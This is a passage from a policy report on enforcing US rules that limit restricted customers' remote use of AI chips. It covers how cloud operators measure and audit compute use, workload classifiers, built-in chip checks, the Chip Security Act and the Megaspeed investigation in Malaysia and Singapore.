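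Counting all restricted use works less well when the customer has several suppliers. Suppose the invented provider cuts its restricted customer to 757 H100s, and the customer rents 757 more from each of three unconnected operators. The customer now has 3,028 chips and 47.9 million TPP, slightly more than before, and each of its four suppliers is below the threshold. Any of the three operators may have freed its 757 chips by moving permitted customers onto a licensed delivery. The four blocks are less useful than 3,000 chips in a single building for one large training run, but nearly as useful for answering users' queries or training several smaller models.

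In the AI Diffusion Rule's exception for small shipments, the Bureau of Industry and Security set a yearly limit on the total that all exporters could send to a single final recipient, even if the chips passed through different intermediaries. The exception also required a statement from the recipient. A similar limit for compute would give each restricted company and its affiliates one shared ceiling, and they would have to tell each operator how much they already rented elsewhere. A company near its ceiling would have reason to understate that amount, and an operator that saw only its own 757 chips couldn't tell whether the statement was true.

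## Measuring use and checking the operator's records

A regulator that limits a restricted customer to 757 H100s needs a reliable count of the chips the customer uses, but doesn't have to decide which chips those are. Only the operator's own staff are in a position to make that count. They already count carefully because they bill by the chip-hour. Customers check those bills for overcharging, but neither the customer nor the operator has a commercial reason to check that the operator has reported everything to a regulator.

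### What the operator already records

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Lennart Heim and colleagues (2024) examined what cloud providers can record without reading customers' code or data. They interviewed six providers between October 2023 and February 2024, and proposed that providers keep usage records, check customers' claims against them and cut off customers who break the rules. Although the paper predates the remote-access rule and mainly concerns very large training runs, the records it describes are still the obvious place to start.

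| Record | How much compute? | Who used it? | What for? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | The amount the customer may use | The company that signed | Only what the customer declared |
| Bills | Chip-hours paid for, including reserved chips that sat idle | The company that paid | Almost nothing |
| Scheduler logs and chip assignments | Which machines each account had, and when | The account, but not the company behind it | A rough idea, from the size and length of jobs |
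| Power readings | Whether machines were busy, and roughly how busy | Nothing | Often whether the work was training |
| Network traffic | Which machines worked together | The addresses that sent and received data | Hints, such as a very large file leaving after weeks of steady work |

The assignment records matter most under section 744.24, because its threshold depends on how many chips a customer can use at one time. Bills are a less reliable measure of use, because two customers can pay for the same chip-hours. Suppose a bank reserves 100 chips for a 30-day month but uses them only half the time, and its contract lets the operator resell the unused hours. The bank pays for 72,000 chip-hours, and a second customer pays for the 36,000 that the bank didn't use. The operator has then billed for 108,000 chip-hours, although the chips could supply only 72,000.

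Heim and colleagues call measuring a customer's total use "compute accounting", and describe two ways to do it. The theoretical method applies the usual formula for total operations with an assumed utilisation rate. The empirical method uses readings from the chips, memory or network. A customer with 3,000 H100s for 30 days could in theory perform at most about 7.7 × 10²⁴ operations with 16-bit numbers, or 3.1 × 10²⁴ at 40 percent utilisation. A regulator can easily calculate the maximum from billing data and use it to rule out training runs too large for the customer to have completed. Only with the empirical method can the regulator establish what the customer did with the rest of its capacity.

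Heim and colleagues judged that customers could falsify their names and addresses but would find it very difficult or impossible to alter billing data. This is reassuring if only customers might falsify records, and the paper mostly treats the provider as the regulator's helper. But under the remote-access rule the operator may itself need a licence, and it can alter every record in the table.

### Whole machines and encrypted work

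Large customers often rent whole machines and install their own software. The operator then can't see individual jobs and may have no software on the machines to report how heavily the chips are used. But it knows which machines it handed over and when it got them back. This is better evidence for the threshold than the log of a busy shared pool. A customer with 95 eight-chip servers has 760 H100s at its disposal, just over the limit, whatever it does with them.

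A customer can also encrypt its work while it runs. Many recent chips have a trusted execution environment, a protected area where the operator can't read the customer's code or data. The operator then loses most of the little it could learn about the content of the work. It can still measure how much the customer used, because the encryption doesn't hide the number of machines, the hours, the electricity or the volume of traffic.

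Heim and colleagues describe how an honest customer might use the same technology to prove one fact about its work, such as which data it trained on, without revealing anything else. For example, an online shop relying on the exemption for recommender systems might prove that its chips ran only an approved ranking program. In 2024 nobody had fully validated these methods in commercial use, and a customer with something to hide wouldn't volunteer to use them.

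Some data centre companies rent out only space, cooling and electricity, and their tenants bring their own chips. This arrangement is called colocation. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) quotes Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, as saying that colocation companies "may have limited visibility over the ultimate users". A colocation company has an electricity meter and a list of people who entered the building, but the assignment records belong to the tenant, so a regulator would have to request them from the tenant.

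### Telling training from other work

Most cases under section 744.24 depend on the amount of compute, but the kind of work can also give an operator a reason to ask questions. If the studio in Kuala Lumpur said it was rendering game scenes but its chip activity looked like model training, the operator should ask whom the model was for.

In a large training run, the chips all compute at high power, then exchange results at lower power, and repeat this cycle about once a second. Work for users is less regular because requests arrive at random. Researchers have used these differences to build workload classifiers, programs that infer the type of work from physical or technical readings. By 2022 classifiers had reached 95 percent accuracy on a public dataset covering ten kinds of AI model. Heim and colleagues warned that researchers had run most of these test jobs themselves, in more controlled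 conditions than those in a commercial data centre, and that even a 5 percent error rate might be too high if each mistake led to a report to a regulator.

Newer classifiers do better, at least on ordinary work. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) took nine readings once a second that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. They collected 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from laptop chips to the B200. Their classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2 percent accuracy. It caught 98.9 percent of the training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the others.

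That last figure would create a lot of work. Suppose an operator runs 10,000 jobs in a month and 100 of them are training. The classifier would catch 99 of the 100 but also flag about 303 of the other 9,900, so three out of four alerts would be false. An operator could use these alerts to decide which customers to ask for an explanation, but they would be poor grounds for cutting anyone off.

Accuracy also fell, to between 43 and 87 percent, on the hardest cases in which Rahman and Tajdari disguised training as other work. Their readings come through software that the operator controls, so they say that if the operator is the suspect, the hardware must stop it from switching off or falsifying the readings.

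An external sensor does not depend on the operator's software. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo (2026) used an external probe to measure the power draw of one Nvidia H200 ten million times a second. Using 930 five-second recordings, his classifier distinguished training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on models that were not in its training data. A regulator could hardly attach a probe to each of 10,000 chips, but it might attach probes to a sample.

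Metering the building would be much cheaper. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter on a data centre's power supply that takes at least two readings a second. When the operator did not try to hide training, their method detected at least 96 percent of runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1 percent false alarm rate. A day has 288 five-minute periods, so that rate would produce about three false alarms daily. They therefore also combined a day's readings, which cut the rate to 0.1 percent per run. Training that used the best disguise they found was still detected at least 87 percent of the time, and small-scale training suggested that it would need 93 to 267 percent more compute to reach the same result.

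These results are good for a cheap instrument, but no one has yet obtained them in a real data centre. In the simulation, one large job accounted for 90 percent of the computing power, whereas the invented provider's restricted customer has 30 percent of the chips. That customer's rhythm would also be mixed with those of many others. Kimpson and colleagues add that other work with a similar cycle would set off the alarm too.

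None of the three experiments ran on more than eight real chips at once, far below the threshold of 758. All three also concern training, but a recommender system has to be trained too, so the Bureau couldn't tell from a correct alert whether a customer qualified for the exemption. Even a perfect classifier could show only that someone behind the reseller's account had trained a model, and the operator would still have to find the carmaker through the ownership and customer checks.

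### Balancing the chip-hours

An operator's record of one customer is easier to trust if it fits into an account of the whole fleet. Every installed chip has 24 hours a day, and the operator should be able to say where they went:

installed chip-hours = customer use + internal use + idle time + maintenance + unexplained difference

For the invented provider, an auditor could work through a month in this order.

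1. List every chip by serial number, with the dates it was installed and removed, and compare the list with the chip seller's deliveries.
2. Multiply the chips by the hours. 10,000 chips for 720 hours make 7.2 million chip-hours.
3. Add up each customer's hours from the assignment records. A chip that one customer reserved and another borrowed counts once in this total, with a note of both customers.
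4. Add the operator's own use, such as testing or training its own models.
5. Add the time that machines were broken or under repair, and match it to repair records.
6. Add idle time, using power or chip readings.
7. Investigate the difference, and only then group the customers by parent company and compare each group with the licence.

Earlier examples treated 500 of the provider's chips as idle. In practice, some would be under repair or in use by the provider's own engineers. The month might then look like this, with invented figures.

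| Item | Chip-hours | Equivalent chips running all month |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted customers | 4,680,000 | 6,500 |
| Restricted customer | 2,160,000 | 3,000 |
| Internal use | 72,000 | 100 |
| Maintenance | 144,000 | 200 |
| Measured idle time | 72,000 | 100 |
| Unexplained | 72,000 | 100 |
| Total installed | 7,200,000 | 10,000 |

If the unexplained 1 percent represents 100 chips running continuously, those chips total 1.6 million TPP. The gap could easily come from jobs that crashed before the scheduler logged them, or from machines whose clocks are out of sync. A 5 percent gap would be 360,000 chip-hours, or 500 chips running all month, and those chips would total 7.9 million TPP, still below the 12 million threshold.

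The same percentage gap in the records covers many more chips in a larger fleet. With 100,000 chips, a 1 percent gap equals 1,000 chips and 15.8 million TPP, so an operator could account for 99 percent of its capacity and still be serving an undeclared customer above the threshold. To rule that out, it would have to account for about 99.3 percent. The largest operators therefore need the most accurate records, though they probably also have the best software for keeping them.

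A monthly balance can also hide a short burst of use. The provider's 5 percent gap could be 500 chips for the whole month or 2,143 chips (33.9 million TPP) for one week. An auditor who balanced each day separately would find out which. Jobs that run past midnight will cause more small errors in daily balances, but an auditor can check those against the next day's records.

The sixth step is the easiest to get wrong. If the operator calculates idle time by subtracting everything else from the total, the account always balances, and any use the operator failed to record is counted as idle time. Idle time therefore needs its own evidence, such as electricity readings. A busy machine draws considerably more power than an idle one, so the readings for a machine listed as idle for a week should be low throughout that week.

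Electricity is much less useful for the first step, counting the chips. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles for Whole-Facility Data Center Infrastructure* (2026) cites a test in which H100 servers peaked at 8.4 kilowatts, although the manufacturer rated them at 10.2. Suppose a hall's servers draw 10.5 megawatts at peak. The hall contains 1,250 eight-chip servers, or 10,000 chips, if each server draws the measured 8.4 kilowatts, but only about 8,235 chips if each draws the rated 10.2. The difference amounts to 28 million TPP, more than twice the threshold. Newer hardware makes the estimate even less certain if the auditor doesn't know what is installed, since a single rack of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips uses 190 to 230 kilowatts, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026).

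Malaysia is about to face this difficulty, as its government plans to require data centres to disclose their electricity use and the number of AI chips they import. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) relays the view that power data could expose discrepancies but that counting chips from it is "virtually impossible". The government also has no list of chips to compare the data with. The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs* reported that the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament on 1 December, "We do not even know who is importing these chips." He has asked Washington for the names. Until somebody supplies a list of past deliveries, an operator can leave a hall of chips out of its accounts and still make the rest balance.

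### Material unaccounted for

Nuclear inspectors draw up a similar balance for plants that handle uranium or plutonium. They take the opening stock, add what arrived, subtract what left, and compare the result with the closing stock they measure. If a plant begins with 200 kg, receives 900 kg and ships 850 kg, it should have 250 kg. If they measure 245 kg, the other 5 kg is "material unaccounted for".

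The figure is rarely zero in a plant that processes powders and liquids, because scales have errors and material sticks inside pipes. Inspectors therefore calculate how large a difference ordinary measurement error could produce, and investigate when the actual difference is larger. In 2003 Japan disclosed that its Tokai reprocessing plant couldn't account for 206 kg of plutonium, about 3 percent of everything it had separated since 1977. Officials later revised the gap to 59 kg after reconsidering how much had gone into waste and how much had decayed. Nobody showed that any had been stolen, but 206 kg would be enough for some 25 bombs at the International Atomic Energy Agency's figure of 8 kg each.

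In a large nuclear plant, as in a large fleet of chips, a small percentage error can be a large absolute amount. A plant that processes 8 tonnes of plutonium a year with a 1 percent error can't account for 80 kg, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors therefore balance the plutonium accounts more often and add evidence that doesn't depend on those accounts, such as cameras, seals and instruments that the inspectors own.

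Chips are easier to account for than plutonium because they are separate objects with serial numbers. An inspector can count them exactly, as with whole fuel rods, and any discrepancy needs an explanation. But hours of use leave nothing to measure at the end of the month, so the cameras and the inspectors' own instruments are a better model for compute than the annual stocktake.

### Audits by outsiders

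As the law firms describe it, the remote-access rule requires sellers to keep records of a data centre's customer checks, but it doesn't require anyone to audit how the chips were used. However, according to Katten, a supplier relying on the exemption for recommender systems must tell the Bureau who the customer is, how much aggregate TPP it provided and what checks it performed.

Cloud companies already pay outside auditors to examine their security controls, and many large customers won't sign a contract without seeing the report. An auditor could extend this work to chip-hours by picking machine-days (one machine on one day) at random and comparing the operator's entry for each with power readings, repair records and network traffic. If 5 percent of the entries are false and the comparison would reveal them, an auditor who checks 60 machine-days has a 95 percent chance of finding at least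 one. If only 1 percent are false, the auditor needs to check about 300 for the same chance. Either sample is manageable for a provider with 1,250 servers.

The auditor needs evidence from outside the operator's own database, because a sample drawn from the operator's list will never include a machine that isn't on it. The auditor would need the seller's delivery records and would have to walk through the building. To get any closer to identifying the firm that uses the compute, it would also need access to the broker's customer files.

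TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia will visit customers' sites after delivery to confirm that the chips are where they should be. Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for customers who fail to comply. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended its dealings with Megaspeed by saying that Nvidia had studied Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. If he is right, that is good evidence that Megaspeed didn't ship its chips to China, but it doesn't show whether customers in China were using them remotely. A seller is also an awkward auditor, since it would be investigating its own customers.

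### Checks built into the chips

Chip designers can make some of these records harder to falsify. The most developed method is hardware attestation, in which a chip uses a secret key installed at the factory to sign a reply to a challenge. A verification server then checks the signature and the reported configuration against a list of genuine chips and approved software. Nvidia offers attestation in Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service in which a program on each customer server sends readings to Nvidia's cloud.

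Nvidia announced the software as optional in December 2025 and released it generally in May 2026. On 30 November 2026 it said that "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to install it. More than 100,000 chips were already covered. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that the service monitors Nvidia's Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but provides attestation only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The invented provider's H100s are Hopper chips, so it could enrol them but would not get the cryptographic proof.

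Fleet Intelligence also records how busy each chip is, according to Jacobs in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*. These records could supply the missing evidence of idle time if someone other than the operator kept a copy and could trust it. At present the customer installs and manages the program, and the attestation described so far covers the chip and its configuration but does not prove that every reading is complete.

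Location verification times a chip's reply to a distant server to work out how far away the chip could be. TechInformed describes Nvidia's version as similar to other internet-based location services. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km in a millisecond, so if the round trip to a server in Kuala Lumpur takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is within 1,000 km of the server and can't be in Shenzhen. A slow reply may mean that the chip is far away or that the network is congested. The method is reasonably good at confirming that a chip stayed near a trusted server, if attestation also proves which chip replied. According to TecnoAndroid, Nvidia hasn't said exactly how it will establish location during an audit.

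This mostly doesn't address the Bureau's problem with rented compute. The hypothetical provider's chips stay in the right building the whole time the restricted customer is using 3,000 of them.

Some researchers have proposed chips that need a renewable licence to run. Each licence would be a signed permission for a set period or number of operations, after which the chip would slow down or stop unless it received another. A regulator could withhold renewal from an operator that refused an audit, without having to recover the hardware. Rahman and Tajdari mention a 2025 proposal by Petrie to do this through firmware, the basic software inside a chip, without a network connection. But the licence would apply to the chip, so the chip would still run for any customer the operator assigned to it. To restrict customers, the issuer would have to tie each permission to a named account and rely on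 the operator to identify who was behind the account.

Jacobs reports that Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software can't disable a chip, a choice meant to calm fears of hidden "kill switches". Those fears are reasonable, because anyone who stole the licensing key, or prevented the issuer from sending renewals, might be able to shut down thousands of chips that hospitals and banks depended on.

| Check | Chip | Place | Workload | Consumer | State in late 2026 |
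|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | Yes, if the auditor inspects serial numbers | Yes | Partly, from records and readings | Only as far as the customer files go | Feasible, but the remote-access rule doesn't require it |
| Hardware attestation | Yes | No | Confirms the configuration, not normally the job | No | In use on newer Nvidia chips |
| Location verification | Only with attestation | Approximately | No | No | In early use, with the audit method undisclosed |
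| Renewable licence | Yes | No | No | No, unless the issuer relies on the operator's customer records | A proposal |

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some of this technology. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, would have made exporters fit advanced chips with location verification within 180 days of the act becoming law, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*.

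The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, but reports differ on how much of the original bill it kept. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, which relied on a press release from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, says the bill would require location verification. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) says it would not force companies to add location tracking or remote shut-off, and would accept some existing business practices instead.

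In early December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, describes a requirement for "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism", which sounds closer to the milder version. Because of the "or", a company might comply with software that keeps an inventory but never verifies a location. The bill isn't law yet, but its chances look good because Congress has passed a defence package every year for half a century.

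A requirement to report changes of end user could do more to address rental than location tracking would. According to ZDNet Korea, the committee's version gave the Commerce Department a year to write rules for reporting unauthorised movements of chips or changes of end user. If the final text keeps the part about end users, and the department counts a new cloud customer as a new end user, operators or sellers might have to report changes that no sensor in the chip can detect. The same defence package includes the AI Overwatch Act, which Eastland says contains provisions against Chinese firms' remote access to advanced chips abroad.

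### Confidentiality and the operators' objections

Operators promise their customers confidentiality, and usage records can be sensitive even if nobody reads the customers' data. If a competitor learned that a laboratory had taken 20,000 chips for three months, and learned when the laboratory's power use dropped, it could guess when the laboratory would release its next model. Malaysia's trade ministry doesn't yet have details of operators' Chinese customers. Tan called this understandable, since operators had never had to disclose them and most were bound by confidentiality agreements. He recommended a secure reporting system that would identify affected facilities without exposing commercial information.

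A regulator could reduce the exposure by splitting the records between itself and the auditor. The auditor would see account names, machine assignments and contracts. The regulator would receive the fleet's monthly balance, a total for each restricted parent company and any difference that the auditor couldn't explain. Permitted customers could appear only as numbers unless something went wrong. Heim and colleagues suggested a similar arrangement, in which regulators could get high-level figures on request and detailed records would stay confidential unless needed for an investigation. The weakness is that a restricted customer disguised as a permitted one would also appear only as a number. The auditor would therefore have to check the identities of a sample of permitted customers, which should probably include all large accounts.

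Operators also object that sending readings to Nvidia, their main supplier, would show it how busy their chips are, which could help it negotiate their next order. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia doesn't automatically receive location data from every customer that uses the software, but this may change as more customers have to enrol. Operators would have less reason to object if the data went to an auditor that didn't sell chips.

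The industry has also argued that the technology isn't ready. Eastland reports that an industry group that includes Nvidia had said tracking chips was untested and might be technically infeasible. Nvidia then made its own tracking software compulsory for foreign neoclouds, so it is hard to argue that tracking technology in general isn't ready. The argument holds up well for workload classifiers, which raise false alarms and have been tested only on a small scale. It is much weaker for reconciliation, which mostly uses records that operators already keep for billing.

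## Enforcing the licence against operators and customers abroad

Suppose the invented provider's two sites are in Malaysia, and an auditor finds that its restricted customer has 3,000 chips, about four times the threshold, without a licence. To fine the provider, the Bureau also has to establish what the provider knew and identify an export, reexport or transfer that broke the rules. It then has to find a penalty that matters to a company with no office in the United States.

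### What counts as knowledge

Under US export law, a company that is aware of a high probability that something is true counts as knowing it. Officials can infer that awareness if a company disregards facts it already has or deliberately avoids learning more. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) calls the Bureau's growing emphasis on this full definition the most important current enforcement trend.

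The Kuala Lumpur games studio was training a driver-assistance model for a Shanghai carmaker. If the provider had seen their contract, it would plainly have known whom the model was for. If the provider's engineers had only noticed a games studio receiving huge quantities of road video from Shanghai, and nobody had asked why, the Bureau could still argue that the provider was aware of a high probability that the model was for a company there.

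The provider can't protect itself by telling its sales staff not to ask. The Bureau of Industry and Security warns exporters not to "self-blind", and says that deliberately avoiding bad information would usually make a penalty worse. Officials can also treat an employee's knowledge as the company's, so an account manager who hears about the carmaker informally and keeps quiet may put the company in breach.

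A company may normally rely on what its customer tells it, but it must check if there is a red flag (a warning sign). For advanced chips, the red flags published by the Bureau of Industry and Security include a buyer with almost no presence online, an unknown installation address, and a customer whose headquarters or ultimate parent the seller can't locate.

Section 744.24 adds a red flag for missing customer information, and a seller that doesn't resolve it is presumed to have known. Suppose a server maker asks the provider who is using the 1,000 chips that the provider rents to a reseller, and the provider answers that its contracts are confidential. The server maker could get the names through an independent auditor or apply for a licence. If it ships without doing either, it has to overcome the presumption, and on a literal reading it might be in breach even if all the reseller's customers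 turned out to be Malaysian.

The presumption is strongest against a seller with a delivery pending. The wording quoted by the National Law Review concerns what a data centre tells a seller, and doesn't obviously cover a reseller that refuses to answer the data centre. If the Bureau accused the provider itself of an unlawful transfer, it would probably have to rely on the ordinary definition of knowledge. An operator that has stopped buying chips may never face the seller's questions.

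The presumption would also be much less useful in a criminal case. Prosecutors have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a defendant acted wilfully, and missing paperwork would hardly be enough for that.

### A transfer in which nothing moves

The Bureau also needs a transaction, and a change of use can count as one even if no chip moves. WilmerHale quotes the Bureau's statement that an in-country transfer includes a change "from a non-prohibited end-use to a prohibited end-use". If the provider's restricted customer goes from 700 chips to 3,000, that change happens when the customer gets its 758th chip, so the provider needs a licence before then.

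With a mixed pool, the provider could still argue that no particular chip's use had changed. The Bureau could answer that section 744.24 describes the use of a whole data centre, so when the centre's service to restricted customers passes the threshold, the use of every covered chip in it changes, including those that serve hospitals. The Bureau would then not have to match jobs to serial numbers. But if one extra chip for one customer took the centre past the threshold, the provider would have unlawfully transferred thousands of chips, which a court might well find excessive.

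If a customer uses 700 chips at night and 800 by day, the data centre passes the threshold every morning, and the Bureau could count each morning as a separate transfer. The operator can avoid this by capping the account at 757 chips.

### Notices to recipients

According to Legal 500, section 744.24(e) requires the seller to warn recipients about later changes of use. The seller must also tell recipients to follow the Bureau's know-your-customer guidance, according to the National Law Review.

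A notice helps the Bureau mainly as evidence. An operator that received one would find it hard to claim it had never heard of the rule, which matters when prosecutors have to prove wilfulness. The notice doesn't establish that the operator knew who its customers were. The duty to give notice applies to transactions from 19 November 2026, so chips already in racks on that date came without one.

### The deadline of 17 February 2027

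The 90-day transition does not cover every data centre that was already serving a restricted company. If the restricted customer had 3,000 chips before the rule, the provider has 90 days. If the customer went from 700 to 3,000 in December, the provider needed a licence straight away. The case of a customer that went from 3,000 to 4,000 is less clear, and a cautious operator would hold it at 3,000 until the Bureau decided.

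The timetable is also very tight. US regulations generally give the agencies involved 90 days to decide a licence application or refer it to the President, and some delays don't count towards the 90. If the Bureau registered an application on 20 November, the day after the rule took effect, it could leave the application undecided until 18 February and still be on time, but the operator would already have missed its deadline. Reuters reported in August 2025 that the Bureau's licensing backlog was the longest in more than three decades.

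The Bureau of Industry and Security says an operator that misses the deadline will "face future export restrictions", which would affect chips it has not yet received. An operator whose application has not been decided by 17 February must choose between cutting off a paying customer and risking its supply of chips. The Bureau could remove that choice by letting service continue while an application is pending.

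### The claim about section 744.23

The Bureau also says that some rentals were unlawful before the new rule, under its reading of "for an entity" in section 744.23. Holland & Knight quotes the preamble as saying that this control "is not, and has never been limited" to cases where the restricted company receives the chips. The Bureau includes cases where that company was the purchaser, or the main remote user with more than half of the compute. It advises companies in violation to report themselves.

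The part about purchasers is convincing. If a Shanghai company pays for a rack and has it delivered to a rented room in Jakarta, then in any ordinary sense the exporter sent it there for that company.

The part about remote users is much weaker. The words "for an entity" contain no percentage, and the National Law Review notes that the 2023 rule didn't expressly mention computing services. Wiley Rein cites the Bureau's earlier advisory opinions in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* and concludes that until now US export controls did not bar data centres from giving remote access to users in places where the chips themselves would need a licence.

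The Bureau's May 2025 guidance is also hard to reconcile with the claim. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, the Bureau announced that supplying advanced chips to cloud providers that train models for Chinese companies was a red flag for weapons or military-intelligence uses. If a licence was already necessary whenever a Chinese company was the main user, it is odd that the Bureau did not mention this in the guidance. The Bureau could reply that the guidance concerned dangerous uses and did not affect other requirements.

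US courts are reluctant to let an agency punish someone under an interpretation that the person couldn't reasonably have foreseen. An accused company would probably raise this defence against a penalty, because Congress exempted the Bureau's rules from most ordinary judicial review, which limits how companies can challenge them in advance. The defence should have a good chance if the company rented out spare capacity and a Chinese customer's share gradually grew past half. It would have a worse chance if the company had bought the hardware with a particular Chinese customer in mind, as in the reported Indosat case.

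Reporting a violation voluntarily normally reduces the penalty, and since 2023 the Bureau has treated a deliberate decision to conceal a significant violation as an aggravating factor. But an operator that reports a rental it believes was lawful gives the Bureau evidence to argue that it wasn't, so many operators will presumably take legal advice and wait.

### Megaspeed

The Megaspeed investigation is the best-documented attempt to enforce these controls against a foreign operator, though it began long before the new rule. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, is Nvidia's largest buyer in South East Asia, according to LB.ua's *США проводять розслідування щодо сінгапурської компанії Megaspeed через чипи для Китаю* (2026), citing the BBC. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that the company had separated from a Chinese games company in 2023.

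*The Megaspeed Investigation* (The Legal 500, 2026) sets out the official account, which the Commerce Department and the Department of Justice gave in a joint statement (2026). According to that account, investigators asked for Nvidia's sales records in May 2025. In June, Singaporean officers joined the inspection of Megaspeed, and Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. The Justice Department then took over the lead in a criminal investigation.

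Nvidia's decision may not have stopped the supply. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites a New York Times report that a Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months. Nvidia has argued that the Commerce Department gave it permission to ship to Megaspeed. The China specialist Chris McGuire asked whether the "no sell" decision covered subsidiaries. The joint statement doesn't address his question, according to RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), a partisan account.

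Reports also differ on why Commerce's own inquiry stalled. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a New York Times report that connects the halt to the lawyer's intervention. RedState, citing the same newspaper, adds that the Justice Department asked Commerce's agents to pause. That request may simply have been meant to protect a criminal case. Commerce says its agents followed procedure.

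The government took much longer than Nvidia to restrict Megaspeed. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that Senator Maria Cantwell accused Commerce on 15 November 2026 of delaying despite repeated warnings. Eight days later, Revell (2026), in *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*, reported that Commerce had added Megaspeed to the Entity List, about 17 months after Nvidia's decision. Officials can list a company without a conviction, but they need reasonable cause to believe that it has acted against US security or foreign policy interests.

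Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and has begun an internal inquiry, and the joint statement announced no charges. The most serious allegation, that it helped move about $2 billion worth of Nvidia chips into China, has not been proved in court. Bloomberg has found documents, filed with a Chinese regulator in November 2026, that describe Nvidia Blackwell servers in a data centre in China linked to Megaspeed's former chief executive. But according to An ninh Thủ đô, it isn't known how the chips got there. If the chips stayed in Malaysia and Megaspeed only rented compute on them to Chinese customers, prosecutors would have to rely largely on the disputed reading of section 744.23.

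### Inspectors and courts

The Bureau has few people to send abroad. Congress raised its budget from $191 million to $235 million for the 2026 fiscal year, but that budget covers every controlled item, from aircraft parts to toxins. The Bureau had about a dozen export control officers overseas in 2024. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that one of them covered all of South East Asia and Australia. The Bureau may have posted more since, and agents can fly in for an important case. Still, if an inspection takes five working days with travel and paperwork, one officer can do about 44 a year, across all industries and countries in the region.

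Officials can't enter a Malaysian data centre without permission, but a refusal can lead to trade restrictions on the company. Under a policy from October 2022, if a host government prevents an inspection for 60 days, the Bureau can begin adding the company to its Unverified List, which makes suppliers wary and removes some licence exceptions. After another 60 days without an inspection, the Bureau can begin moving the company to the Entity List.

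A foreign operator with no US assets can ignore a fine, though its managers may have to be careful where they travel. The Bureau's authority over such an operator comes from the chips, which remain under US export rules wherever they are. The Bureau's powers over US citizens and companies don't extend to it. For example, US persons need a licence before knowingly assisting work on missiles or chemical and biological weapons, but Export Law Blog's *BIS Considers Imposing Export Controls on Remote Access* observes that a foreign server provider isn't a US person.

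An operator that obeys the American rule may also break a local one. China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 lets Chinese companies sue anyone who carries out a foreign government's "discriminatory restrictive measures" against them. An operator that cuts off a Beijing customer could therefore face a claim in a Chinese court, which matters if it has offices or money in China. Elsewhere, the American rule is more likely to conflict with a contract than with a local law. A customer with a three-year reservation can sue for breach, and a Malaysian or Singaporean judge would have to decide whether a change in US law excuses the operator.

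### Help from Malaysia and Singapore

The Bureau can do far more where the local government helps. The Singaporean officers who joined the Megaspeed inspection could use powers that visiting Americans lack. Singapore doesn't forbid the transfer of advanced chips to foreign companies, according to LB.ua, but it can prosecute people who lie about such transfers. In February 2025 it charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading suppliers about who would use servers that might have contained Nvidia chips. A buyer that deceived a supplier about its remote customers could conceivably face a similar charge.

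Cooperation has to be mutual. RedState reports that Singapore held the passport of Megaspeed's former chief executive for eight months while it sought American help to trace server shipments, and that two people familiar with the case described limited cooperation from Washington. If that is right, it gives other governments less reason to help the United States.

Since July 2025, anyone exporting, reexporting or shipping high-performance US AI chips through Malaysia has needed a permit, according to Știrile ProTV's *Malaezia anchetează o filială Megaspeed, client Nvidia, suspectată de deturnarea cipurilor AI*. The trade ministry says it never gave such a permit to Speedmatrix, which rents space in Malaysian data centres and could import chips without one. Customs officers are now checking whether any of those chips left the country. If they did, Malaysia can bring a case under its own law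 regardless of what the US decides.

The permit doesn't apply to rental, because the chips stay in Malaysia. The government's planned duties to disclose chip imports and electricity use wouldn't identify customers. A third duty, to report the ultimate parent of every customer renting more than a few hundred chips, would be more useful to the Bureau than the other two, but Malaysia would be collecting this information mainly for Washington's benefit.

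Besides action against individual companies, the US Bureau of Industry and Security has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the US export-control system. These penalties would put strong pressure on an exporter like Malaysia. But they would also hurt businesses unconnected to the data centre at fault, such as furniture makers, so the United States may hesitate to impose them.

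### Where restricted customers could go instead

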